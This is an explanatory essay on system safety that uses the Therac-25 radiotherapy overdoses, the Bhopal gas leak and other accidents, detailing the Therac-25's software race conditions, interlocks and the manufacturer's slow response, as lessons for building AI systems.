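# Therac-25, Bhopal and the lessons of sociotechnical accidents for AI systems

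## How accidents in complex systems are studied

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, built eleven that went into service in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses at clinics in Georgia, Ontario, Texas and Washington State. Some died, and others survived with serious injuries. The main study of the case is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

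Bhopal, a city in central India, had about a million residents in 1984. On the night of 2 to 3 December, a storage tank at a pesticide plant there released some 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, over people who were mostly asleep. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide Corporation. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, puts the immediate deaths at 3,800 or more, and estimates of the eventual toll are several times higher. According to the Indian government, the gas reached more than half a million people. Like the Therac-25 accidents, Bhopal involved lost safeguards and a failing organisation, but software faults played no part in it.

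*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Therac-25, Bhopal, the Challenger space shuttle and other disasters to argue that the AI industry has yet to learn what those accidents taught about organisations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes a similar case. Both papers rely on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the origins of accidents in the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. A few of its terms have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary speech.

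### The terms, applied to a lift

A *sociotechnical system* is equipment together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. In a block of flats, for example, the tenants' safety in the lift depends on the car, cables and doors, but also on the mechanic who services them, the landlord who pays the mechanic or delays payment, the inspector who visits, and the regulation that sets out what the inspector checks. For the Therac-25, the Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* includes the machine and its room, who had to report accidents to whom, what clinics normally told patients, and the law of medical liability. Dobbe similarly defines an AI system as technical components, human agents and institutions.

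An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as death, injury or damage. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to an accident, whether or not one follows. If a tenant falls down a lift shaft, the fall is the accident, and the hazard is the landing door standing open with no car behind it. Dobbe explains that engineers distinguish the two because designers rarely control every circumstance that turns a hazard into a loss, but they can often rule out the hazard itself. The lift's designer can't control who walks along a dark landing but can do a lot to keep the door from opening when no car is there.

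A *safeguard* is any device, procedure or check meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident, such as a warning sign or a yearly inspection. An *interlock* is a safeguard that makes a dangerous action impossible unless set conditions hold. In an elevator, the landing door stays locked unless the car is behind it, and the motor has no power until every door is shut. Unlike a warning sign, these interlocks protect even passengers who aren't paying attention.

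Interlocks also have drawbacks. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, gives the example of automatic train doors in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The doors must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere if passengers have to escape a fire. These rules can conflict, so someone has to decide how to reconcile them.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused an accident but did not. In this example, the tenant has a near miss if they step forward, feel the draught and grab the door frame in time. The faulty door can then be fixed before anyone is hurt, provided that the tenant reports it and the landlord acts on the report.

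### Triggers, conditions and the "root cause"

Suppose the tenant does fall. The *trigger*, the event that set off the accident, is the tenant walking through the door while distracted. The door opened onto an empty shaft because the mechanic had bypassed the interlock with a piece of wire. He did that because a worn contact kept stopping the lift, and the landlord had put off replacing the contact. These are the *contributing conditions*, the circumstances that let the trigger do harm. Investigators separate the two because they need different remedies. Telling tenants to look up from their phones leaves the wire in place, so a tenant distracted by something else could still fall.

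The psychologist James Reason found that each of the major accidents he reviewed had several causes, all necessary and none sufficient by itself. Many of these causes had been present long before anything visibly went wrong.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with the loss of 193 lives, shows how much can lie behind a trigger. The ship sailed with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. Leveson, following an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, fills in the rest:

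- The first officer was supposed to see the doors closed, but he had gone up to the wheelhouse early to keep to schedule, which was common practice.
- The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light there showed their position.
- The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to bring the bow down.
- The car deck had no dividing walls, so the water that came in ran to one side as the ship turned.

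A few years earlier a sister ship had crossed from Dover with its bow doors open and arrived without incident, so open doors alone were evidently not enough to sink a ferry of this kind.

Official reports and company statements nevertheless tend to name a single "root cause". The named event may well be a real cause, but the choice to stop tracing backwards there is arbitrary. An investigator may stop at an event because it is familiar, because it breaks a written procedure, because someone knows how to fix it, or because going further would embarrass the organisation that commissioned the report. Rasmussen adds a more practical reason, which is that it is hard to trace a cause back through a person. An investigator who finds a cracked bolt will go on to examine how the factory made it, but may stop at a slip by an *operator*, the person who runs or supervises the system while it works, because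 the slip already looks like an explanation.

Tracing an accident's causes further back sometimes shows that an apparent error was not an error. After friendly fire brought down a US Army helicopter over northern Iraq in 1994, the official report noted that the helicopter's pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone. An independent account, which Leveson cites, established that the American commander had exempted helicopters from that rule to deal with a different safety problem, so the pilots were following orders.

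Dekker (2017) uses "the bad apple theory" to describe the habit of blaming operators, which assumes that the system would be fine if not for a few unreliable people in it. The theory has been a poor guide to prevention. In the nineteenth century, American railway managers blamed carelessness for deaths among workers who coupled wagons by hand, and concluded that they could do little except urge more care. Some 16,000 of these workers died between 1888 and 1894. Congress required automatic couplers, and by June 1896 *Scientific American* was reporting a 35 per cent fall in the death rate, even though the railways had not finished installing them. This fall within three years was presumably due to the couplers rather than to workers taking more care.

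An investigation that stops at the wrong cause can also miss a chance to prevent a later accident. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables. The pilot, who had worried about this kind of failure and taught himself to steer with the engines alone, landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. But the incident had also shown that the door could look shut from outside when it was not, and that the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a fully loaded Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. The American regulator ordered changes that removed the hazard from every DC-10 only after this second accident.

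Singling out one cause of an accident is sometimes justified. Hanley (2021), in *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?*, considers how people explain a fire. In an ordinary factory, they call the spark the cause and take the oxygen for granted. In a factory where sparks are routine and oxygen is normally kept out, they call the oxygen the cause. John Stuart Mill thought such choices too capricious to analyse, but Hanley argues that they make sense once one knows their purpose. A court that must assign liability and an engineer who wants to prevent the next fire can reasonably single out different causes of the same event. This seems right, and the error in the DC-10 case was to treat an answer about who was at fault as an answer about what needed repair.

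An investigation can also be too broad. Investigators can always find more contributing conditions, and one who blames the whole economy gives an engineer nothing to fix. Leveson herself accepts that simple chains of events are adequate for purely physical failures, such as a corroded tank that bursts.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe whole

Engineers distinguish reliability from safety, although everyday speech treats them as much the same. *Reliability* is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is the absence of accidents. The lift with the bypassed interlock is very reliable because the interlock can no longer stop it, but it is unsafe for the same reason. A lift that won't move whenever dust settles on a door contact is safe, though unreliable.

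Leveson uses the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, to show that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. Its software had to shut off the descent engines when it received a signal from the landing legs. Most likely, the legs produced that signal as they unfolded, while the craft was still above the surface, and the software shut off the engines as specified. No component had failed, and more reliable legs or software would not have prevented the loss, because the mistake was in how the designers had combined the two.

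Greater reliability can make a system less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. Conversely, a worker who prevents an accident by departing from a faulty procedure has behaved unreliably but safely. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Where safety depends on a particular safeguard, such as a door lock, that safeguard needs to be reliable. But a good record does not show that a machine is safe. According to *Medical Devices*, the Therac-25 appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware*, the machine's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took that record as evidence of safety. Kroll and colleagues see the same inference in AI, where developers treat a model's high benchmark score as a property of the whole system in which people will use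 it.

### What the evidence is worth

Most of what is known about accidents like these comes from case studies, which rely on documents that other people produced for other purposes: public inquiries, court records, depositions (sworn testimony taken before a trial), regulators' files and companies' own reports.

One problem in studying accidents is hindsight. Investigators know the outcome, so they tend to ask what the operator did wrong rather than what made sense to do with the information on the screen at the time. Reason observes that even where a component was faulty, people judged afterwards that the right human action could have prevented the disaster or made it less severe. After an accident, that is nearly always true. Blaming managers instead of operators does not solve the problem. Kroll and colleagues maintain that the risks behind the major disasters were well known beforehand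 and that organisations failed to act on them. The risks often were known, but investigators look for the warnings that came true, and few people catalogue the memos that equally worried staff wrote at plants where nothing happened.

It helps to compare the system that failed with a similar one, such as the *Herald of Free Enterprise* with its sister ship. Broughton compares the Bhopal plant with Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, and reports that safety equipment and procedures at Bhopal were far below the standard at Institute. Anyone who compared the two plants before the accident in December 1984 could have seen the difference.

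The other weakness is that the people who know most about an accident usually have something to lose by describing it. Leveson and Turner remark that fear of liability and lost business makes the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to obtain, as their own study shows. No official body ever investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced the story together from lawsuits, correspondence and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They had no direct information about how AECL managed its software development and had to infer most of it. Lawyers in one lawsuit tried to depose the programmer, who had written the code alone, but the parties settled first, and Leveson and Turner never learned anything about the programmer's background. Many of their sources are not publicly available, so later writers cannot easily check them. Leveson and Turner acknowledge these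 limits and the risk that they filtered the facts unintentionally. Their account of what the machine did is better supported than their account of why the company built it as it did.

The record on Bhopal is very large, but interested parties dispute it. Union Carbide has long attributed the disaster to sabotage, though Broughton says numerous independent sources have challenged that claim. The Indian government was not neutral either. It owned 22 per cent of the company that ran the plant, and a 1985 law made it the sole legal representative of the victims.

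Even the Bhopal death toll changed over the course of the litigation. According to the Supreme Court of India in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), the government's figure in a 1988 High Court order was 2,660, the 1989 settlement of $470 million assumed about 3,000, and the government counted 5,295 when it returned to court in 2010 to ask for more money. Estimates from outside the courts are higher. Broughton cites figures of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades, while *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (2023) gives a total of up to 30,000. The figures differ partly because some cover only the first days and others include deaths from illness years later.

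Better science could have narrowed the range, but much of the data no longer exists. Many survivors left the city and never returned, so researchers lost track of them. The medical commission that studied survivors about a decade later had too little local weather data to model the cloud precisely. *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* (2012) describes how the commission estimated each person's exposure from how far from the plant they had lived, how long they had been in the gas, and whether they had run or taken shelter. The same paper puts the leak at 27 metric tons, well under the 40 tons given in most other accounts.

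## Therac-25: the machine and its software faults

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to treat tumours. Electrons do not travel far into the body, so doctors use them on shallow tumours. For deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which penetrate further. Having both treatments in one machine saved clinics from buying two. The Therac-25 delivered electrons at energies from 5 to 25 million electronvolts (MeV), and X-rays at 25 MeV only.

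### The beam and the turntable

Both treatments began with the same narrow beam of electrons, concentrated enough to injure anyone in its path. The equipment that made the beam fit for treatment sat on a turntable, which rotated to one of three positions:

- In the electron position, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area, so that no single spot received too much.
- In the X-ray position, the beam struck the target. The X-rays then passed through a flattener, a filter shaped like an upside-down ice-cream cone, which made them even across the treatment area.
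- In the field-light position, the beam was supposed to be off. A lamp and a mirror showed where it would fall, so that the operator could line up the patient.

In the electron and X-ray positions, the turntable also put an ion chamber in the beam's path to measure the dose. The field-light position had no ion chamber because nobody expected any radiation there.

The flattener absorbs most of the radiation that enters it, so to deliver a useful dose the machine had to run the electron beam at about 100 times the current it used for electron treatment. This creates the basic hazard of any machine with both modes. If the beam runs at X-ray current while the turntable is in either of the other two positions, no target or flattener stands in the way, and the patient can receive a lethal dose in under a second.

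### What the computer took over

Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this hazard with electromechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had such interlocks, as well as separate protective circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam.

AECL had developed the Therac-20, and the simpler Therac-6 before it, with the French company CGR. Both were older CGR machines with a small computer added. As Leveson and Turner explain, the computer only made them more convenient, and the hardware could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to duplicate all the old safety hardware. The Therac-25's computer moved the turntable, checked its position and switched on the beam, so little else protected the patient if the program made a mistake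 about the turntable.

Other industries were also replacing hardware interlocks with software at the time, partly to save money. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL assumed that software does not wear out. This is true, and a real advantage, but a program can contain mistakes from the start. AECL also assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the calculation. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. The analysis did not justify either number. Both apparently covered only hardware faults in the computer, such as a failed component or a stray particle that upset its memory.

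Much of the Therac-25's software was older than the machine. Its single programmer started from the Therac-6 software, which dated from 1972. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, so AECL borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electrons. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of this until a fault turned up in both the Therac-20 and the Therac-25.

The program divided its work among several tasks that ran in turn. A scheduler restarted them every tenth of a second, beginning with the most urgent. The tasks exchanged information through *shared variables*, memory locations that one task could write to and another could read. But nothing stopped one task from changing a variable while another was using it.

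Programs built this way are prone to *race conditions*, software faults in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control. Two clerks selling theatre tickets from one paper seating plan have the same problem. If the second clerk looks at the plan before the first has crossed out the last seat, both will sell it. This happens rarely, but it can happen even when both clerks follow the procedure correctly.

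### The Tyler fault

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for electron treatment on his upper back. The prescribed dose was 180 rads (units of absorbed radiation), and a typical single treatment is about 200. At the console outside the treatment room, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit instead of "e" for electron. She saw the mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected it, and pressed return to skip through the remaining entries, which were right.

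The screen now showed an electron treatment, with the settings marked "verified" and the message "beam ready", and the operator switched on the beam. "Verified" meant only that the positions set by hand in the treatment room matched those typed at the console.

Meanwhile, the program had done the following:

1. When the operator typed "x", the keyboard task stored her choice in a shared variable made up of two bytes. One task read the first of these bytes to position the turntable. The data-entry routine read the other byte to look up the beam settings.
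2. The data-entry routine loaded the settings for X-rays. It then called another routine to adjust the bending magnets, which steer the beam inside the machine. There were several magnets, each of which needed a delay, and the whole adjustment took about 8 seconds.
3. During these delays the program was supposed to check whether the operator had edited the prescription. It made this check only while a particular *flag*, a variable that records yes or no, was set to yes. The delay routine mistakenly cleared the flag at the end of its first run. For the rest of the 8 seconds, the program ignored edits.
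4. Within those 8 seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and brought the cursor back to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the new choice, and the turntable moved to the electron position.
5. When the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine checked a second flag to find out whether the operator had finished. That flag recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen at some point, which it had done before the correction. The program moved on to the next phase of treatment and did not run the data-entry routine again.

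The turntable was therefore in position for electrons, while the beam had the settings for X-rays. The program appears not to have checked that the two matched. When the operator switched on the beam, it came through at X-ray current, with no flattener in its path and without being spread out.

The program cut the power only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times what the doctor had prescribed. The doctor had prescribed treatment for an area of 10 by 17 centimetres, but the overdose fell on a spot about 1 centimetre across.

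The console reported an underdose, with 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. So much radiation had hit the ion chamber that it *saturated*, meaning that it could no longer register any increase, and it gave a low reading. The console also displayed the message "Malfunction 54". According to *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The machine had paused rather than shut down fully, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient died of complications from the overdose five months later.

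Three weeks after this accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, a man with skin cancer on his face, and "Malfunction 54" appeared again. The patient died on 1 May. This time the operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her to reproduce the message. They found that it appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to bring it up at will. An AECL engineer who tried the same steps could not reproduce the message until Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

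AECL corrected step 3 by clearing the flag only after all the magnets were ready, and step 5 by adding a variable that recorded whether the cursor had moved away from the bottom of the screen. This account of the fault comes from AECL's description to the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Leveson and Turner clarified that description as far as they could, but acknowledge that it leaves some questions unanswered.

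### The same fault in Chicago

Leveson and Turner consider the coding error less important than the decision to rely on software for the machine's safety. The best evidence for this comes from a Therac-20 that a radiation therapy school at the University of Chicago used for teaching.

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, the physicist at a school with a Therac-20, heard about the software fault and wondered whether the Therac-20 had it too. Ever since the school acquired the machine, it had blown fuses and tripped its circuit breakers whenever a new class started. This could happen three times a week while the students were learning and then not at all for months. Borger took two months to find the connection. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and certain sequences of corrections triggered the same bug as at Tyler, which blew the fuses.

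The software fault that killed two people in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago, where the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so no patient was hurt. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident research gets, though the machines differed in other ways.

Later work supports the same conclusion using formal models, simplified descriptions of a system that a computer can search for dangerous states. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) compared models of the Therac-25 and Therac-20 and found the Therac-20 strictly more robust to unexpected operator actions. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks kept the operator from starting the beam until the flattener was in place.

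Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, analysed a similar model of the Therac-25. The model remained safe when the operator pressed the enter key repeatedly, but not when the operator selected electrons by mistake and had to choose again. They describe this failure as the exact race condition behind the real accidents, which isn't quite right. In the models, the danger arises when the operator switches from electrons to X-rays and the flattener is not yet in place. At Tyler, the operator switched from X-rays to electrons, and the turntable moved correctly but the beam settings did not change to match. The models therefore support the general point about interlocks but do not reproduce the Tyler fault.

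The Chicago machine also shows a risk of reusing software. The Therac-20's years of use had shown only that its software and its protective circuits were safe together, but AECL reused some of the software without the circuits. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a review of the case thirty years on, concludes that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, and that nobody can judge it from the software alone. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives a later example from spaceflight. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 because of a malfunction in its control software, which engineers had reused from the Ariane 4 as part of a complete subsystem.

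### The Yakima fault

In January 1987, nine months after the second Tyler accident, a different fault caused an overdose at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads in total: two exposures of 4 and 3 rads to check his position on film, then 79 rads of X-rays.

After the film exposures, the operator went into the treatment room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. He then had to press a "set" button on a hand control, or type "set" at the console, which should have turned the turntable back for treatment. Accounts differ on which he did. The console displayed "beam ready", and he switched on the beam with the turntable still in the field-light position.

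The program had a check for this situation. While the machine was getting ready, a test routine ran repeatedly, often several hundred times for one treatment. It used a shared variable called Class3 to record whether the turntable still needed checking. Any value other than zero meant that it did. Each time the routine ran, it added 1 to Class3, although the programmer could have had it write a fixed number, such as 1, instead.

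Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. On every 256th pass, Class3 was therefore zero, and the program skipped the turntable check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the program could go ahead with the turntable in the wrong position. Leveson and Turner class this as another type of race condition because the outcome depended on when the operator pressed the button.

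The full 25 MeV beam came on with no target in its path and nothing to spread it except the mirror, which scattered some of the electrons. This position had no ion chamber, and the console showed no dose. After 5 or 6 seconds the machine paused. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again before the machine paused a second time. The display still showed only the 7 rads from the film exposures. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that each attempt had delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, or 8,000 to 10,000 in total. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

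The repair was simple. AECL changed the routine so that it wrote a fixed number to Class3 instead of adding 1.

### What testing could have found

A simple calculation shows how easily a tester could have missed the Yakima fault. Suppose that every press of "set" falls on a random pass of the test routine, independently of the presses before it. The chance of hitting the one dangerous pass is then 1 in 256, or about 0.4 per cent. The chance of hitting it at least once in *n* presses is

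1 − (255/256)ⁿ

This comes to about 32 per cent for 100 presses and about half for 177. A tester who pressed the button 50 times would have had a more than 80 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester would have needed about 770 presses. The tester would also have had to check the turntable or measure the dose after each press, because the console gave no clear sign of an overdose.

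These figures probably overstate how often the fault occurred in hospitals. The clinic in Tyler alone treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. If every treatment had carried a 1 in 256 risk, the clinics should have seen many more overdoses of this kind. Presumably operators did not return from the field-light position in this way at every treatment, or the fault also required some other condition. A lower rate would have made the fault even harder to find by testing.

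The fault would also have been hard to reproduce. If the test routine ran every tenth of a second, as the scheduler's cycle suggests, the dangerous pass occurred about every 26 seconds and lasted a tenth of a second. An engineer who repeated the operator's steps after an accident would almost certainly have found a machine that worked. At Yakima, the machine seemed to work perfectly when AECL's engineers tested it. They spent a week checking the hardware before they looked at the software and found the fault.

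The Tyler fault was hard to find for a different reason. It depended on how the operator typed, so running more trials, which improves the chance of finding the fault in the calculation above, would hardly have helped by itself. A tester who always typed slowly, or never corrected an X-ray entry to an electron one, could have run the machine for years without producing an overdose. The operator in Tyler triggered the fault because she was experienced and made the correction quickly.

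AECL had not tested the software very thoroughly. It did a small amount of testing on a simulator and the rest on the complete machine. The quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

Better tests might have caught one of the faults, but they could not have ruled out others. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, wrote in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on the precise timing of an operator's actions. He concluded that designers must prevent such errors from having catastrophic results. Leveson writes that engineers could test older, mainly electromechanical machines almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures came from parts wearing out, and for those a long record of reliable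 service was good evidence of safety.

Engineers still sometimes accept a component because it has run for a long time without failing, which they call a *proven-in-use* argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* uses the two Therac-25 faults to test this reasoning. Both faults were in the software from the start, and each needed a particular condition that arose more or less at random. To an observer, the machine would have seemed to fail at random, like one with a worn part. But a record of safe use covers only the conditions that arose during that use. The Chicago machine could go for months without blowing a fuse, and anyone who looked only at those months would have thought its software sound, but the fuses blew again when a new class of students arrived.

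Reading the code is an alternative to testing it, and AECL eventually hired an outside consultant to inspect the parts that controlled the most dangerous functions, including the spreading of the electron beam and the choice of energy. The inspection found no errors in how these two functions ran, but it gave little confidence in them because the code was complex and used many variables, and time was limited. AECL decided to give both functions interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

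### The doses and the unexplained accidents

All the dose figures are estimates. When clinics simulated the faults, the results varied enormously, partly because the software started the beam at a different pulse rate on each machine. The table gives the estimates Leveson and Turner collected and what is known about the cause of each accident.

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Software fault | Outcome |
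|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Unknown | Survived; lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Unknown | Died of cancer in November 1985 |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure; less than in 1987 | Unknown | Survived with minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 (180 prescribed) | Edit during magnet setting | Died of the overdose |
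| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Edit during magnet setting | Died of the overdose |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 (86 prescribed) | Class3 returned to zero | Died of complications; already had terminal cancer |

Investigators found two separate faults, which together explain three of the six accidents. Leveson and Turner link three deaths to the overdoses. The patient in Hamilton died of her cancer, although the autopsy noted that the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement. Short accounts of the case often simplify it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), for example, names one race condition as the root cause of the accidents and says that at least six patients died.

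Nobody knows which software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents, though there are grounds for suspecting software in each case. In Hamilton, the machine paused after 5 seconds and reported no dose, much as the Yakima machine did in 1987. Miller thought the same fault was probably responsible, though AECL had blamed a faulty switch at the time. The patient who was overdosed at Yakima in 1985 had a striped burn like that of the 1987 patient. The similar burns show that the beam reached both patients in a similar way, but more than one error could have allowed that.

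By February 1987 the FDA knew of at least two other errors in the program that could expose patients to unintended radiation. If the operator pressed certain editing keys after typing the command for "beam on", the program treated the keystroke as confirmation and started the exposure. If the prescribed dose was below a certain value, the program substituted a different dose without telling the operator.

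There was an earlier sign of trouble with editing. AECL's quality control manager testified that, in February or March 1985, the company had found a problem with the "cursor up" key at the Marietta clinic and one other. It found the problem again that summer. Both times the problem occurred in service mode, and AECL believed it had fixed the fault. Technicians used service mode for maintenance, and according to *Medical Devices* it allowed them to bypass some of the interlocks. The operator in Tyler used the same key to correct her entry a year later, but there is no way to establish whether the problems were related.

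## Therac-25: why the overdoses went on for nineteen months

Between June 1985 and January 1987, evidence of overdoses at four clinics reached AECL in letters, phone calls and a lawsuit. AECL repeatedly replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injuries. The clinics had no way to check this, and most did not know that other clinics had also asked whether the machine was at fault.

### Marietta and Hamilton, summer 1985

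On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman came to the Kennestone Regional Oncology Center in Marietta, Georgia, for electron treatment near her collarbone. Surgeons had recently removed a tumour from her breast. When the beam came on, she felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. Her skin was warm but unmarked.

The area soon became red and swollen. Her oncologist at first blamed her disease or a normal reaction to treatment, and her doctors kept sending her back to the same machine. About two weeks after the accident, the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her. The clinic could not look up what the machine had done that day because its printout feature was switched off. The director of radiation oncology later said the staff were confused because they had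 never seen an overdose of that size.

Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, as it did at Tyler the following year. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. AECL's quality assurance manager later told the FDA that the company first heard of the accident in March 1986, when it received the patient's lawsuit, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". Leveson and Turner date the lawsuit to November 1985, and Still said that AECL received official notice of it that month. Whichever date is right, AECL did not investigate when Still called, and the other clinics heard nothing about the accident.

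The second accident happened seven weeks after the first, at the Ontario Cancer Foundation's clinic in Hamilton. The patient, a 40-year-old woman, was there for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds with the message "H-tilt", and the display read "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed four times, and the same thing happened each time. The machine then required a full reset before it could continue. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. When the woman returned three days later with burning pain and swelling in her hip, the clinic suspected an overdose and took the machine out of service.

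This time AECL sent an engineer. He could not reproduce the malfunction, and AECL came to suspect one of the three microswitches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. Each switch supplied one digit of a three-digit code, so a single bad connection could make the position ambiguous. AECL also found that the plunger meant to lock the turntable could extend when the turntable was well out of position, which gave the computer a second false signal. Both defects were real, and AECL changed the position code so that the computer could still read it if any one switch failed. It also added a software check that the turntable was moving when it should be.

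In September 1985, AECL told clinics that the changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But when it wrote to the FDA, it admitted that it could "only suspect" the cause. Before the changes, AECL had asked users to check the turntable by eye, but its letter to four American clinics did not mention that a patient had been hurt. After the changes, the clinics went back to normal procedures.

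### Yakima and Tyler, December 1985 to April 1986

AECL modified the machine at Yakima on 5 and 6 September. In December, a woman treated there developed a burn in parallel stripes on her right hip. She finished her course of treatment on 6 January, before the staff decided the burn was abnormal.

The staff then looked hard for a cause. The slotted trays that held blocks in the path of the beam could have produced stripes, but the clinic had already discarded the trays it had used. Chemotherapy seemed an unlikely cause because it should have affected the other treated areas too. When the staff learned that the woman slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed the pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes.

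The hospital staff wrote to AECL on 31 January. On 24 February, AECL's technical support supervisor replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage. He gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of the safety devices added after Hamilton, citing AECL's figure of a five-orders-of-magnitude improvement in safety.

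At Tyler on 21 March 1986, the patient was alone in a shielded room, and the operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. After the first exposure he felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He knew from eight earlier treatments that this was wrong, so he started to get up. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient felt a shock in his arm. He went to the door and pounded on it until she opened it.

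A doctor saw that the patient's back was very red but suspected only an electric shock. Hager, the clinic's physicist, found the machine's calibration correct, and the clinic used it for the rest of the day. The next day the clinic shut it down, and two AECL engineers tested it but could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to Hager, AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him that they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April.

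The second Tyler accident happened four days later. The intercom was working by then, so the operator heard the patient moaning and ran into the room. Hager took the machine out of service at once and began the experiments that exposed the fault.

### What the operators had to go on

*Overtrust* is relying on a machine more than its performance warrants, so that its errors go unchecked. Therac-25 operators who read an error message had little reason to do anything but press a key to carry on, even though doing so can look like overtrust.

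The machine could stop in two ways. A *treatment suspend* required a complete reset. A *treatment pause*, meant for less serious problems, kept all the settings and let the operator resume by pressing "P", up to five times before the machine suspended the treatment. In each accident for which the sequence is known, the machine stopped with a treatment pause.

Pauses were common. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 stops for dose-rate problems on some days. An operator who had only ten pauses a day would have pressed "P" about 5,000 times in two years, probably without hurting anyone. The Tyler operator testified that the machine often stopped and displayed low-dose-rate or other messages, and that she had become insensitive to them. She had also been told in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

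Operators could learn little from the machine's error messages. Many consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which identified a channel in the electronics. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. A sheet on the side of the machine at Tyler described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low, but the operator could not have learned that from anything at the clinic.

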